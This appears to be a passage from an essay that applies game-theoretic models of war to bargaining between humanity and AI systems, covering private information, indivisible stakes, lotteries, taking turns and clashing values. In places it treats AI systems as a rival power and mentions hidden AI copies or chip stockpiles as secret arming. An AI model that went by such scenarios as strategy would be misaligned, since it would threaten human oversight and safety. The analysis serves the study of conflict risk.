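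Whether war follows from uncertain costs therefore depends on whether either side can make a final demand. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008) point out that nearly all earlier models had no real bargaining before the war, because the two sides either settled on the first offer or fought. According to Fey and Ramsay, Leventoğlu and Tarar changed the timing so that a side could go to war even in a period when it makes a proposal, and found equilibria with no risk of war.

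Fey and Ramsay prove that if each side's cost of war could be anything from zero up, then in an equilibrium with no war each side gets exactly its p on average, however resolute it is. A resolute party can do better than a reluctant one only where there is some risk of war. A party that thinks it is more willing to fight than others believe may therefore prefer a procedure that carries that risk.

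Uncertainty about strength is harder to get around. In the example with p = 0.4 or 0.7, a procedure that never leads to war must give a strong first party at least 0.63. It must give a weak one the same amount, or the weak one would claim to be strong. That leaves the second party at most 0.37. If it attacked without negotiating, it would expect 0.54 against a weak opponent and 0.27 against a strong one. This averages 0.405 if the two are equally likely, so it prefers to attack. No procedure can guarantee peace here unless the chance that the first party is strong is at least about 63 per cent. Between 63 and 73 per cent, a single final offer risks a war that a better procedure would avoid.

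Baliga and Sjöström also work out the lowest risk of war that any procedure can achieve. Applying their steps to this example, with the first party equally likely to be weak or strong, gives about 21 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under the single offer. A mediator could achieve this by asking the first party how strong it is. If it says "weak", it gets about 0.52. If it says "strong", it gets 0.63 with a probability of 59 per cent, and otherwise there is a war. Because of that risk of war, a weak party that claimed to be strong would also average 0.52, so it gains nothing by lying and a claim of strength is believable.

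It would be difficult to keep the parties to this, because once the first party has admitted it is weak, the second expects 0.54 from attacking it, more than the 0.48 the mediator has promised. Baliga and Sjöström describe a remedy by Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, in which the mediator hides part of what it has heard. Here it would sometimes propose 0.63 for a party that had admitted weakness, so that the second party couldn't infer much from the proposal. If it does this with the right frequency, the risk comes back down to 21 per cent. The mediator must still walk away from 41 per cent of the parties that say they are strong, even though both sides would by then rather settle.

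Often both sides have private information. Suppose each side has a hidden strength, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, which can raise its chance of winning by up to s. If their hidden strengths are equal, each side has an even chance of winning. War reduces each side's payoff by d/2. Baliga and Sjöström's formula implies that peace can be certain only if d is at least s. Otherwise the risk of war is at least 1/2 − d/(2s), whatever bargaining procedure they use.

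| Largest effect of each side's hidden strength (s) | Possible values of p | Least risk of war, d = 0.01 | Least risk of war, d = 0.1 | Least risk of war, d = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 47.5% | 25% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 49% | 40% | 10% |

To see where the 25 per cent comes from, take s = 0.2 and suppose both sides have the greatest possible hidden strength. Each expects to win 60 per cent of the time, because its opponent's expected strength is average, so after costs it demands 0.55. Together they demand 1.1, which is 0.1 more than there is to divide. A third party could add the missing 0.1, and Fey and Ramsay discuss subsidies of this kind from another state or an international organisation. It is hard to think of a third party that would subsidise a settlement between humanity and AI systems.

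The formula doesn't support some historians' argument that war is most likely between equals. Two sides that agree they are almost equal can split the goods almost equally, but if one side is clearly stronger, they may still fight over how much stronger it is.

### The parallel with trade

The method comes from a theorem about buying and selling that the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. A seller has a lowest price it would accept and a buyer has a highest price it would pay. Each knows only its own, and the possible values overlap, so a sale would benefit both in some cases but not in others. Under the theorem, no procedure can ensure that they trade exactly when a sale would benefit both, if both take part voluntarily and nobody subsidises them. The seller has a reason to overstate its price and the buyer has a reason to understate what it would pay, and the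 payments needed to remove both incentives exceed the gains from trade. If each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, even the best procedure misses every sale in which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by less than 25.

Bargaining to avoid war is easier than bargaining over a sale in one respect. When fighting destroys something, both sides know that some deal would be better for both, whereas a buyer and a seller may not know whether they should trade at all. Fey and Ramsay note that trade, too, can always be efficient when everyone knows there is something to gain from it. When only the costs of war are hidden, splitting the disputed good according to each side's chance of winning, p and 1 − p, works like a price that every buyer and seller would accept.

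Hidden strength removes that settlement, because strength affects what both sides can get by fighting. If the first party's p is 0.7 instead of 0.4, the second party's payoff from war is lower, but only the first party knows it. Used car sales have a similar problem. Only the seller knows the car's quality, which also affects its value to the buyer, so a price that suits a buyer of an average car may be too low for the owner of a good one.

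Fey and Ramsay also drop the usual assumption in economics that traders can't back out of a signed contract. States can go to war after seeing the terms of a settlement, and they may have learned something about each other from those terms.

### Can both sides be too optimistic?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two sides disagree about their relative strength, each thinking it can gain more by fighting than by negotiating. Fey and Ramsay objected in 2007 that fully rational parties couldn't go to war for this reason. If I am willing to fight because I have private evidence that my chances are good, I can infer from your willingness to fight that you have favorable evidence too, and I should reconsider my chances.

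Suppose each side holds half of the goods, s = 0.4, and war costs each side 0.05. Suppose also that war happens only if both sides choose it, and that a side chooses it only if its hidden strength is at least 0.75. A side with a strength of exactly 0.75 would face opponents who average 0.875. Its chance of winning would be 0.45, so war would be worth 0.40 to it and it would rather keep its half. The same reasoning then applies to the weakest type still willing to fight, and so on until no type of either side chooses war.

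Baliga and Sjöström analyse the version in which either side can start a war alone. A side's decision then matters only if the other side would have stayed peaceful, and staying peaceful is a sign of weakness. With the same numbers, each side attacks unless its hidden strength is below 0.25. Peace survives only when both sides are below 0.25, which happens one time in 16. A side between 0.25 and 0.75 attacks, but would have preferred peace had it known that its opponent also wanted war. Baliga and Sjöström connect this with Blainey's observation that leaders often become gloomier on the eve of a war.

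The dispute is therefore about whether a side that doesn't want war can prevent it. Usually it can't, because a state that declines to fight an invader doesn't keep its half. Fey and Ramsay's own later theorem assumes that either side can turn to force, and under that assumption hidden strength does cause war. The 2007 argument fits best where fighting requires both sides to take part.

Optimism can also survive when nobody hides any facts. Before the First World War, British leaders based their confidence on their financial power and German leaders based theirs on military technology and strategy. Baliga and Sjöström treat this as private evidence about which factor decides wars. Humans and AI systems could have the same disagreement even if both knew, for example, that one side planned faster and the other controlled more of the power stations. If no one has fought a war with mature technology,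 no past war can show who is right.

### Learning from offers and from fighting

Fighting and bargaining both reveal private information. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003) models two sides that bargain while they fight. Each can learn from the offers the other makes and refuses, which may be misleading, and from battle results, which neither side can fake. War ends once they have learned enough, and in Slantchev's equilibrium they learn more from the offers than from the battles. *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (Powell 2004) also treats war as a process in which each side risks collapse, and compares uncertainty about costs with uncertainty about strength.

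Learning through offers ought to be quick. If the first party refuses the low offer of 0.36, the second party learns that the first party is strong and would like to offer 0.63 immediately, before there is much fighting. A weak first party can foresee this, so it also refuses 0.36 and waits for the better offer. The low offer then no longer separates weak from strong, and the second party might as well offer 0.63 at the start. The idea that frequent offers bring quick agreement is called the Coase conjecture, after the economist Ronald Coase, who reasoned similarly about a monopolist that can't resist cutting its price later.

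In his 2006 article, Powell doubts that private information can explain long wars. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years, and he cites Fearon's observation that after a few years the fighters on both sides usually understand each other's abilities and resolve quite well. He also objects to using private information to explain the Second World War in Europe. Britain made a series of concessions in the 1930s, when it was very unsure of Hitler's aims. It became less willing to make them as it learned more, and by 1939 it thought it was facing somebody it would rather fight than satisfy. In a model where private information is the only obstacle to a settlement, a state would never rather fight an opponent than satisfy it, because the side that gives way always keeps what war would have destroyed.

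Baliga and Sjöström (2023), in *Long Wars*, defend private information as a cause of war against the objection that such wars should end quickly. They assume that the sides can make a lasting, enforceable deal at any time and can make offers as quickly as they like. Either side can still refuse to settle and fight on, hoping the other will collapse.

In a version of their model with numbers close to the earlier example, the second party collapses at a rate of 10 per cent a year, a weak first party at 15 per cent and a strong one at about 4.3 per cent. The first party therefore again outlasts the second with a probability of 0.4 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong. While the war lasts, each side gets a quarter of the yearly benefit from the goods and half is lost. Both discount the future at 5 per cent a year. Fighting to the end is then worth about 0.58 of the goods to a strong first party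 and 0.375 to a weak one. The second party expects 0.54 against a weak opponent and 0.29 against a strong one.

Suppose the second party thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the first party is weak. It expects about 0.48 from fighting to the end. A strong first party won't take less than 0.58, which would leave the second party 0.42, so the two can't settle immediately if the first party is strong. In every equilibrium, the war against a strong first party has at least a 27 per cent chance of lasting six months or more, and at least a 16 per cent chance of lasting a year or more, however fast the offers come.

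Those are minimum figures. In one equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström construct, the second party offers nothing for almost ten years. If neither side has collapsed by then, the first party's survival has lowered the chance that it is weak to about one half, and the second party offers enough to end the war. This equilibrium depends on rather convenient assumptions about what each side would infer from unexpected offers, so the minimum figures are the safer guide.

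Patience makes immediate settlement harder, and the condition for delay always holds when the parties care enough about the future. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a strong first party can't settle immediately with the second party if there is more than a 51 per cent chance that the first party is weak. At 1 per cent, the threshold falls to 11 per cent. A patient side cares less about losses during the war and more about who ends up with the goods. If humans and AI systems expect to live for a very long time, this effect makes immediate settlement harder for them.

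The Coase conjecture also fails if deals don't bind, the case Fearon emphasises in *Fighting Rather Than Bargaining*. If the side making offers can withdraw or revise them, accepting a modest offer reveals weakness and invites a harsher one. A weak party may therefore prefer to keep fighting.

Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, find that this worry doesn't always apply. In their model, the side that made an offer can take it back after the other has accepted it, but in equilibrium it never does. The original offer was already the least that the accepting type would take, so learning its type doesn't help the side that made the offer get a better deal. In the example above, a weak first party that has accepted 0.36 would prefer war to anything less. They attribute the difference from Fearon's result to the battles in his model, which reveal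 information whether or not anybody makes an offer.

Information from outside the bargaining can reopen a settlement. Suppose the second party played safe and settled for 0.37, leaving 0.63 to the first. Years later, a leak shows that the first party was weak all along. The second party now knows that it can expect 0.54 from war, so the first party has to give up at least 0.17 to keep the peace, although neither side's true payoff from fighting has changed.

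### Holding out for better terms

Patience can also delay a settlement without anybody fighting. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon argued that a long future makes agreements easier to enforce, because a side that cheats loses more future cooperation. But it also gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms, because the terms will last longer.

In a simple version, two deals are possible, one giving the first party 0.55 and the second 0.45, and the other the reverse. Until one side gives in, each gets only 0.40 a year. In the equilibrium where each side gives in at random at a steady rate, the dispute lasts ten years on average at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, and a hundred years at 1 per cent. Each side does no better on average than if it had given in on the first day. Private information adds to the delay when neither side knows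 how much the other loses by waiting, because each can then hold out to make its own losses look small.

Holding out is less of a danger when an existing settlement lies inside the bargaining range, because the old terms continue while the parties argue about new ones, and neither side can credibly threaten to end them. It is more of a danger when the parties first settle, or when they have to divide goods that nobody holds yet, such as resources in space.

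### Which private facts would run out

A private fact about something constant can surprise the other side only once. If the first party's p stays at 0.7, the second party doesn't need to learn it again, as long as it remembers. So the risk over a long period depends mostly on how often new private facts appear. If one appeared every century and each carried a 1 per cent chance of war, peace would last 10,000 years on average.

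Blainey and Kissinger both thought that new private information keeps arising between states. In their view, war brings the two sides' estimates of their strength together, and during the following peace the estimates drift apart until there is another crisis. Much of that drift has causes that technological maturity would end, above all the development of new weapons. Baliga and Sjöström describe models in which one side attacks because it suspects the other of secretly developing a weapon. Once everyone knows every weapon that can be built, neither side can suspect the other of developing a new one.

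But a side can still hide how many of the known weapons it has. Suppose that arming costs a side 0.05, and that an armed side beats an unarmed one 80 per cent of the time. If both sides were sure to be unarmed, either could secretly arm, attack and expect 0.72 − 0.05 = 0.67 instead of its half. If both were sure to be armed, either could secretly disarm and save the 0.05, because the other wouldn't dare to attack. So neither situation lasts, and each side arms some of the time without the other knowing when. Baliga and Sjöström credit this argument to Meirowitz and Sartori, who conclude that war must then happen with some probability. The parties create the private information themselves by arming in secret, and they need no new technology to do it. Hidden copies of AI systems or hidden stores of computer chips would work well for this.

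Secret arming changes a side's payoff from fighting, so power isn't strictly constant, though the parties couldn't tell that it had changed.

Some plans also stay private because they work only if the other side doesn't know them. Suppose the first party's p is 0.7 only because it has found a flaw in the second party's power grid. If it proved this, the second party could repair the flaw, and p would fall to 0.4. So the first party can't show why it deserves 0.63, and the second party has no reason to believe it without proof.

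Resolve would also keep changing, as new leaders and generations take different views of what a war would cost them. A settlement can allow for this if both sides know p. With p = 0.5, each side prefers an even split to war, however small its cost of war. If the first party holds 0.54 instead, the second party will fight once its own cost of war drops below 0.04. Settlements near p therefore withstand changes in resolve better than those near the edge of the bargaining range, although the model in which both sides know everything treats them all as equally stable.

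A side's aims may be the hardest private information to learn. *Slow to Learn* (Spaniel and Bils 2018) models a side that is unsure how much the other wants to conquer it. With a single final offer, this is equivalent to being unsure about the probability of winning. When the sides bargain while fighting, though, the usual learning breaks down, and types with different aims never fully separate. The paper's example is the weeks between the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Afghanistan, when the United States tried and failed to reach a settlement that would have left the Taliban in power.

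Talking may resolve uncertainty about aims better than uncertainty about strength. *Policy bargaining and militarized conflict* models two sides that bargain over a policy without knowing which policy the other prefers. War can be unavoidable in this setting, but talking beforehand can sometimes bring peace, even if the messages themselves don't affect either side's payoffs. A side always gains by convincing the other that it is stronger than it is, but a side that misstates which policy it wants may end up with one it doesn't like. This is somewhat reassuring, but aims could keep changing even if strength stays constant, especially if people and AI systems can rewrite what they want.

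Better inspection could shorten all of this, and programs that read each other's code might reveal more than any human inspector could, though outsiders already find it difficult to measure what AI systems can do. But the parties would have to agree to be inspected. Baliga and Sjöström describe a model in which a country refuses inspections whether or not it is armed. If inspectors found weapons, a nervous neighbour might attack in self-defence, and if they found none, a greedy one might attack for the oil. Their example is Saddam Hussein, who had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and didn't reveal the truth either time. In that model, doubt about whether the country is armed helps to keep the peace, so a party could reasonably refuse inspection even when it has nothing to hide.

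## Formal models: stakes that cannot be divided

So far the two sides could divide the goods however they liked. Suppose instead that they have complete information but dispute a single object that is worthless in pieces. The first party's share is either 1 or 0. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.1, neither share lies in the bargaining range, so whichever side would get nothing prefers to fight. Constant power doesn't prevent this, because the sides can't divide the object in proportion to their strength.

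How often an indivisible stake leads to war depends partly on how the cost of fighting is counted. In Powell's notation, war destroys a fraction of the prize, so a side that holds nothing has nothing to lose and will fight at any odds above zero. Fearon instead subtracts a separate cost from each side's payoff. If that cost is 5 per cent of the object's value, a side with a 3 per cent chance of winning lets the other side have the object. In his version, an indivisible stake leads to war only if the costs of fighting are small enough and neither side is too weak.

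### Paying the side that goes without

Fearon doubts that many real disputes are over stakes that cannot be divided, because states usually argue about several things at once and can compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues. Before the age of nationalism, princes often bought, sold and partitioned land. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

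Fearon doesn't calculate how much else the parties need to have, but the calculation is short. Suppose the indivisible object makes up 40 per cent of everything the two sides value, and the rest can be divided freely. One side can take the object plus another 10 per cent of the total, leaving the other side with half, and neither wants to fight. This works as long as the side without the object can get at least the 45 per cent it would expect from fighting, so the object can be worth up to 55 per cent of the total. A deal is easier if the two sides value the object differently. If the object is worth 60 per cent of the total to the first side and only 30 per cent to the second, the first can take it and the second can take everything else, which is worth 70 per cent to the second.

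Side payments therefore fail only when a single object is worth more than half of everything to both sides, or when something stops the sides from paying. Fearon thinks the second is the usual case, and that the obstacle generally lies in domestic politics. In the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War, the two candidates could in principle have alternated, one ruling for three years and the other for one, but this would have broken so many conventions that no government could have carried it out at home. Nationalism has similarly made land harder to trade, which Fearon illustrates by contrasting the Congress of Vienna with the negotiations after the First World War. He also cites the political scientist James Morrow, who argues that private information keeps states from linking one dispute to another.

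### Drawing lots instead of fighting

Powell goes further and denies that indivisibility is a separate cause of war. War over an indivisible object is a lottery in which the first party wins the object with probability p, the second wins it with probability 1 − p, and fighting destroys a fraction d of its value. The two sides could draw lots with the same odds and skip the fighting. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.1, each expects 0.5 of the object's value from the draw and 0.45 from war. Both prefer the draw to war as long as it gives the first party a chance between 0.45 and 0.55, so they can bargain over the odds even though they cannot divide the object.

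The argument covers any way of settling the dispute that wastes something, as long as both sides have complete information. Any such method gives the object to one side or the other, with some probability and after some loss. A lottery with the same probabilities and no loss is better for both sides. This holds even for the risk-seeking parties whom Fearon had to exclude, since they too prefer a coin flip for a prize worth 1 to one for a prize worth 0.9.

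The sides still have to agree on the odds of the draw. If the second party doesn't know whether p is 0.4 or 0.7, the two sides will haggle over the odds as they would over shares, and run the same risk of war.

States that agree on each side's odds of winning a war could draw lots instead of fighting. Powell argues that they don't because they can't commit to accepting the result. He compares the draw to arbitration. Two firms in a contract dispute both gain from arbitration if their chances there are about the same as in court, because arbitration is cheaper. But they gain nothing if the loser can go to court anyway.

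Suppose the two sides hold a fair draw and the second party loses, leaving it with nothing. Because power is constant, its chance of winning a war is still 0.5 and it expects 0.45 from attacking, so it attacks. Both sides can foresee this, and a draw followed by a war is worth 0.45 to each of them, no more than a war without a draw. A war in Powell's model eliminates the loser, so nobody has to trust it to accept the outcome, but a draw leaves the loser as strong as before. Constant power therefore doesn't remove this cause of war, and it keeps the loser's threat from fading.

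Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* makes the same point about two countries that draw lots for a holy site. In his fuller list of the causes of conflict between rational agents, he also separates the ability to commit from the ability to randomise, both of which a peaceful draw needs. The second looks easier. Each side could put a 0 or a 1 in a sealed envelope, with the first side winning if the numbers match. As long as one side picks its number by a fair coin flip and neither can see the other's in advance, the result is fair whatever the other side does.

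DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that AI agents may have ways to bind themselves that humans lack. But a party that can bind itself gains nothing from a lottery unless the other party can too. Suppose the AI systems can't go back on the draw and humans can. If humans win, the AI systems get nothing. If the AI systems win, humans fight, and the AI systems expect 0.45. A fair draw therefore gives them an expected 0.225, half of what they could expect from fighting straight away. Even if they were certain to win the draw, they would still end up in the war and expect 0.45.

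### Taking turns

Some indivisible goods yield a benefit every year, so the sides don't have to decide permanently who gets them. Fearon mentions alternation as a possible compromise but doesn't work it out. The calculations below use Powell's model, in which the benefit is worth 1 in every period and a war decides permanently who gets it, but they are not Powell's or Fearon's.

If the two sides hold the object in alternate periods, the side out of possession gets nothing now, 1 in the next period, nothing in the one after, and so on. With discount factor δ, this is worth an average of δ/(1 + δ) per period. Fighting is worth 0.45 per period, so the side waits if δ/(1 + δ) is at least 0.45, or δ is at least about 0.82. At δ = 0.99 waiting is worth 0.497, so it waits, but at δ = 0.8 waiting is worth 0.444, so it attacks. The side in possession faces the same choice when its turn ends, because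 the other side will fight if it refuses to leave. The side in possession therefore leaves if waiting for its next turn is worth at least 0.45.

Taking turns requires no outside enforcement. The waiting side keeps the peace because its turn is coming, and the side holding the object gives it up because refusing would mean war. Patience makes this arrangement work, although it made shifts in power more dangerous. Shorter turns also help. If δ is 0.99 per year, turns of up to nineteen years are safe.

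Holding a new lottery in every period also works, but only if δ is at least 0.9, because the side that has just lost can't be sure of getting the object next time. Fearon's real-world example seems to be a repeated lottery of this kind. Mafia dons apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families, and a family that lost one contract could presumably hope to win another.

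The turns have to match the balance of power. If p = 0.7, a patient first party expects 0.63 from war, so it won't accept having the object only half the time. It must have the object between 63 and 73 per cent of the time, so two years in every three would work. The split in Fearon's Spanish example, three years for one prince and one for the other, would suit patient rivals if the favoured side's p was between about 0.72 and 0.83.

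The sides can combine turns with side payments by giving all the other goods to whichever side doesn't currently have the object. The table shows how much this helps when p = 0.5 and d = 0.1.

| Object's share of total value | Most that the side without it can have | Shortfall compared with fighting | Lowest δ at which taking turns works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none | turns not needed |
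| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Taking turns fails if holding the object adds enough to a side's strength. Suppose d = 0.1 and the side holding the object wins a war with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5. When its turn ends, it expects 0.54 from fighting and less than 0.5 from leaving, however patient it is, so it fights. If both sides are patient, possession needs to add only about 0.056 to the holder's chance of winning for this to happen. The rotation would then shift power back and forth even if technology and resources never changed.

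### How a stake becomes indivisible

Very few things lose all their value when divided. Land is easy to divide, yet people have fought for generations over territory they refused to split. Goddard (2009), in *Constructing Indivisibility*, attributes this to how politicians justify their claims. They choose arguments to gain a bargaining advantage, but the arguments have unintended effects. Some build ties between the two sides and let each see the other's claim as legitimate. Others appeal only to the politicians' own supporters and lock the politicians into positions from which they can't recognise any rival claim. When both sides are locked in, the territory becomes indivisible in practice.

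Goddard criticises rational-choice theorists for assuming indivisibility away, and other scholars for treating it as the automatic result of ethnic or religious attachment. Ron Hassner puts more weight on attachment, at least for sacred sites. In summaries of his work on *holy places*, he traces their indivisibility to how believers experience the sacred, and thinks sharing is possible only at minor folk sites, "where it matters the least". *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* is more optimistic about dividing sacred land, based on evolutionary and cognitive research on religion.

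Powell discusses earlier work by Goddard and Hassner but is not persuaded by it. He is interested in whether states bargain harder over some things than others, but argues that even when they do, both would do better with a lottery than a war. This is correct if each side values an even chance of getting the object half as much as the object itself. But the arguments that make a territory indivisible can also rule out the lottery. A government that has told its people a city is theirs by right can hardly stake it on a coin toss, because agreeing to the toss concedes that the other side has a claim. Fearon makes a similar point about alternating kings. In such cases even a perfect commitment device would not produce a settlement, because nobody would be willing to use it.

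Goddard's theory also describes how an old settlement can break down while relative power stays constant. Suppose two sides have split a territory equally, with p = 0.5 and d = 0.1. Over the years, the first party's leaders win support by insisting that the territory is one whole, until their people value their half at 0.2 instead of 0.5. They still value the whole at 1, so war is still worth 0.45 to them, and they now prefer war to the split.

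The reverse can also happen. In a later chapter, *How Northern Ireland Became Divisible (and Why Jerusalem Has Not)*, Goddard compares a settled dispute with an unsettled one.

### What humans and AI systems might be unable to share

The three causes of war that Goldstein concentrates on are information failures, shifts in power and missing focal points (shared features, such as borders or cities, around which both sides could agree to limit a war). Indivisible stakes are not among them, which is reasonable for the resources he has in mind, since energy, computer chips and money all divide easily. Forms of control are better candidates for indivisible stakes.

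One indivisible stake is final authority. The international-relations scholar Hans Morgenthau held that two authorities can't both be sovereign over the same territory, a view that *On the Indivisibility of Sovereignty* presents as long established. If humans and AI systems live under one legal order and disagree about, say, whether an experiment on digital minds is lawful, somebody's decision has to stand. Dividing authority by subject would still require somebody to decide which subject a case belongs to. Taking turns is risky because whoever holds final authority could use its turn to change the rules or the army.

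Final authority may still be easier to share than it sounds. Each disputed case could go to a panel drawn by lot from an equal number of human and AI judges. The cases would then form a long series of small lotteries, as with the construction contracts, and a side that lost one would have little reason to fight over it. The arrangement would be in danger only when a single case was worth a large part of everything at stake. Alternatively, the two sides could hold separate territories, each with final authority in its own. Goldstein suggests granting territory to AI systems for a different reason, to give the two sides more in common and so more focal points.

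Control of a single enforcement system is harder to share. If one network of sensors and weapons were strong enough to stop anybody from breaking the settlement, whoever commanded it would have far more than the 0.056 advantage that makes turn-taking fail. The two sides could install two keys, so that the network acts only when both agree. That would protect them from third parties, but it couldn't enforce the settlement against either of them, because the offender would refuse to use its key. Two separate systems of equal strength avoid this problem, but the two sides would have to keep spending on deterrence.

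The last candidate is the sole use of a place. Humans need the Earth to stay cool and breathable, and AI systems might want to cover it with power stations and let it heat up. The Earth can't be used in both ways at once. A trade looks easy if AI systems can work elsewhere in the solar system, because the Earth would then be worth far more to humans than to AI systems. It would be much harder if AI systems had picked up a strong attachment to the Earth from human writing, or if the Earth were worth more than 55 per cent of everything to both sides for some other reason.

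## Formal models: values that cannot be reconciled

Humans who want a cool Earth and AI systems that want to cover it with power stations disagree about what the planet is for. But Fearon's bargaining argument requires only that both sides dislike waste, not that they share any values. Suppose humans want energy for cities, and AI systems want it for calculations that no human finds worthwhile. If each side cares only about how much energy it gets, then at p = 0.5 and d = 0.1 both prefer any split that gives each side between 0.45 and 0.55 to war, just as two sides with identical tastes would.

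*Stall Wars* (Spaniel, Bils and Judd, 2020) models wars that take time to finish, with each state holding a share of the disputed good while the fighting lasts. If one state is more patient than the other, there may be no settlement that both prefer to war. The danger is greater when the more patient state is powerful but holds the smaller share during the war.

In a simplified version with the usual notation, a war lasts ten years, after which each party is equally likely to win, and d = 0.1. During the war, the first party holds 0.3 and the second holds 0.7. The second party has a yearly discount factor of 0.91, so it cares mostly about those ten years, and war is worth an average of about 0.60 to it. The first party has a discount factor of 0.99, so it cares mostly about what comes afterwards, and war is worth an average of about 0.44 to it. The two values add up to more than 1, so no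 fixed division satisfies both parties.

Both would do better if the second party kept 0.7 for ten years and then accepted an even split. But after ten years, the second party would face the same choice again and would rather stall through another war than hand over the goods. So this is a commitment problem, even though it comes from a difference in values and p stays constant.

A clash of values threatens a settlement mainly when a party cares about something besides the size of its own share. It may object to the other side's conduct, refuse to trade, or want to do harm.

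### Objecting to what the other side does

Suppose each side values a unit of goods it holds at 1 and loses k for each unit the other side holds. Humans might lose k because AI systems use their share to create and mistreat minds, and AI systems might have an equally serious objection to what humans do. The derivation below is not Powell's, but adds this one term to Powell's arithmetic.

If the first party holds x, it gains x from its own share and loses k(1 − x) because of the other's. If the sides fight, the winner holds 1 − d, so the first party expects (1 − d)[p − k(1 − p)]. It prefers peace if

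x > (1 − d)p + dk/(1 + k)

The same condition holds for the second party, with 1 − p in place of p. With p = 0.5, d = 0.1 and k = 0.5, each side needs about 0.483 instead of the 0.45 it would need at k = 0, so the bargaining range shrinks from 0.45–0.55 to about 0.483–0.517. Its width is d(1 − k)/(1 + k). At k = 1 only the even split is left, and above that the range vanishes, whatever d is. A party with k above 1 would destroy a unit of its own goods to deprive the other side of one, so when both have k above 1, both benefit from the destruction that normally makes war wasteful.

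The two sides needn't object equally strongly. If the first party's objection is k₁ and the second's is k₂, a range exists as long as k₁ × k₂ is below 1. The table uses p = 0.5 and d = 0.1.

| First party's objection (k₁) | Second party's objection (k₂) | First-party shares that beat war for both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.483 to 0.517 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.517 to 0.530 |
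| 9 | 0 | 0.540 to 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.75 | none |
| 2 | 2 | none |

If only one side objects, a bargaining range always remains, however strong the objection. The objecting side needs a larger share to settle because it loses less from war, which destroys some things it wants gone. Each side therefore has a reason to exaggerate its disgust, whose true strength is another kind of private information.

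When both sides have strong objections, leaving the goods unused is better for each of them than war. With k = 2 on both sides, an even split is worth −0.5 to each, war −0.45, and leaving everything idle 0. But each side would gain 0.5 by secretly using its half, so the deal lasts only if each can see what the other is doing and would respond to cheating by fighting. Under those conditions, a discount factor above about 0.53 is enough to sustain the deal at p = 0.5.

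These results depend on the formula's linear form. The formula assumes that each unit the other side holds is equally bad, that a party minds losing goods in a war but not the killing, and that it cares what the winner does even if the party itself no longer exists. Humans who mind the killing would accept less to avoid war, which widens the bargaining range.

A loss that doesn't grow with the scale of the mistreatment is more dangerous. Suppose humans lose a fixed amount K if AI systems mistreat any minds at all, whether on one planet or a thousand. Only victory can remove that loss, so a larger share is poor compensation. Humans then need a share of at least p(1 − d) + pK to prefer a settlement to war. At K = 0.3 with the usual numbers, that is 0.6, but AI systems would rather fight than leave humans more than 0.55. An objection on one side alone is enough for war once K is above d/p, which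 is 0.2 with these numbers. So a settlement is safer if people's horror at a practice increases with its scale than if they find any instance of it intolerable.

### Refusing to trade at any price

Psychologists use the term sacred values for things people treat as beyond price, such as a holy site or the life of a child. Economists would describe a true refusal to trade as a lexical preference. A party with such a preference compares outcomes by the sacred good first and considers everything else only to break ties, as someone alphabetising names looks at the second letter only when the first letters match.

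A lexical preference is often hard to distinguish from a very high but finite value. As with any indivisible stake, at p = 0.5 and d = 0.1 a party would rather fight than give up an object that makes up more than 55 per cent of the total value it places on all the goods, even if the other side offers all the other goods in return. A party that values the object at twice everything else therefore refuses the same offer as a party that values it infinitely.

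Valuing an object very highly and having a lexical preference for it lead to different choices when the first party is weak. If its chance of winning is 1 in 100 and it values the object at 50 times all the other goods, war is worth about 0.46 of those goods to it, so it keeps the peace as long as it holds at least that much of them. A party with a lexical preference would fight even at one in a million. A strong opponent can therefore deter a weak party that values the object very highly, but it can deter one with a lexical preference only by threatening the sacred object itself.

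The same preference can also make a settlement safer. A party that already holds what is sacred to it will not start a war that puts those things at risk, however much else it could win. If each side holds its own sacred things, neither attacks, even when its share of the ordinary goods is far below what it could get by fighting. Either side could exploit the other's restraint by claiming more and more of the ordinary goods.

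Few people seem to have strictly lexical preferences. Somebody who put a shrine before everything else would spend their whole income on reducing its risk of fire. But treating a sacred value as an ordinary one with a high price doesn't describe people well either. According to *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013), offering people money to give up a sacred value seems to make them less willing to compromise, while offering them another sacred value in return makes them more willing. Researchers have tested these reactions in field experiments with people in real disputes. Neither model allows for the reaction to money, because in both, extra money can't make an offer worse. Perhaps accepting money shows that the value was for sale, whereas exchanging it for another sacred value doesn't.

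If that is right, a settlement that touches on sacred things needs more than one kind of concession. Humans might refuse any amount of energy in return for letting AI systems judge criminal cases, yet agree if AI systems gave up something they would not sell either.

It also matters whether the refusal covers a party's own conduct or the state of the world. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) discusses side constraints, rules that forbid a person to do certain things even for a good result. A person with a side constraint against lying needn't stop others from lying. Likewise, humans who hold that they must never sign away a certain right can live beside AI systems that ignore it among themselves, but humans who hold that nobody may ever violate that right are much closer to the case with the fixed loss K.

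### Wanting the other side harmed

Clifton calls aims "conflict-prone preferences" if they make fighting more attractive than the usual calculations imply. The plainest example is spite, which Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* as a preference for frustrating others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions.

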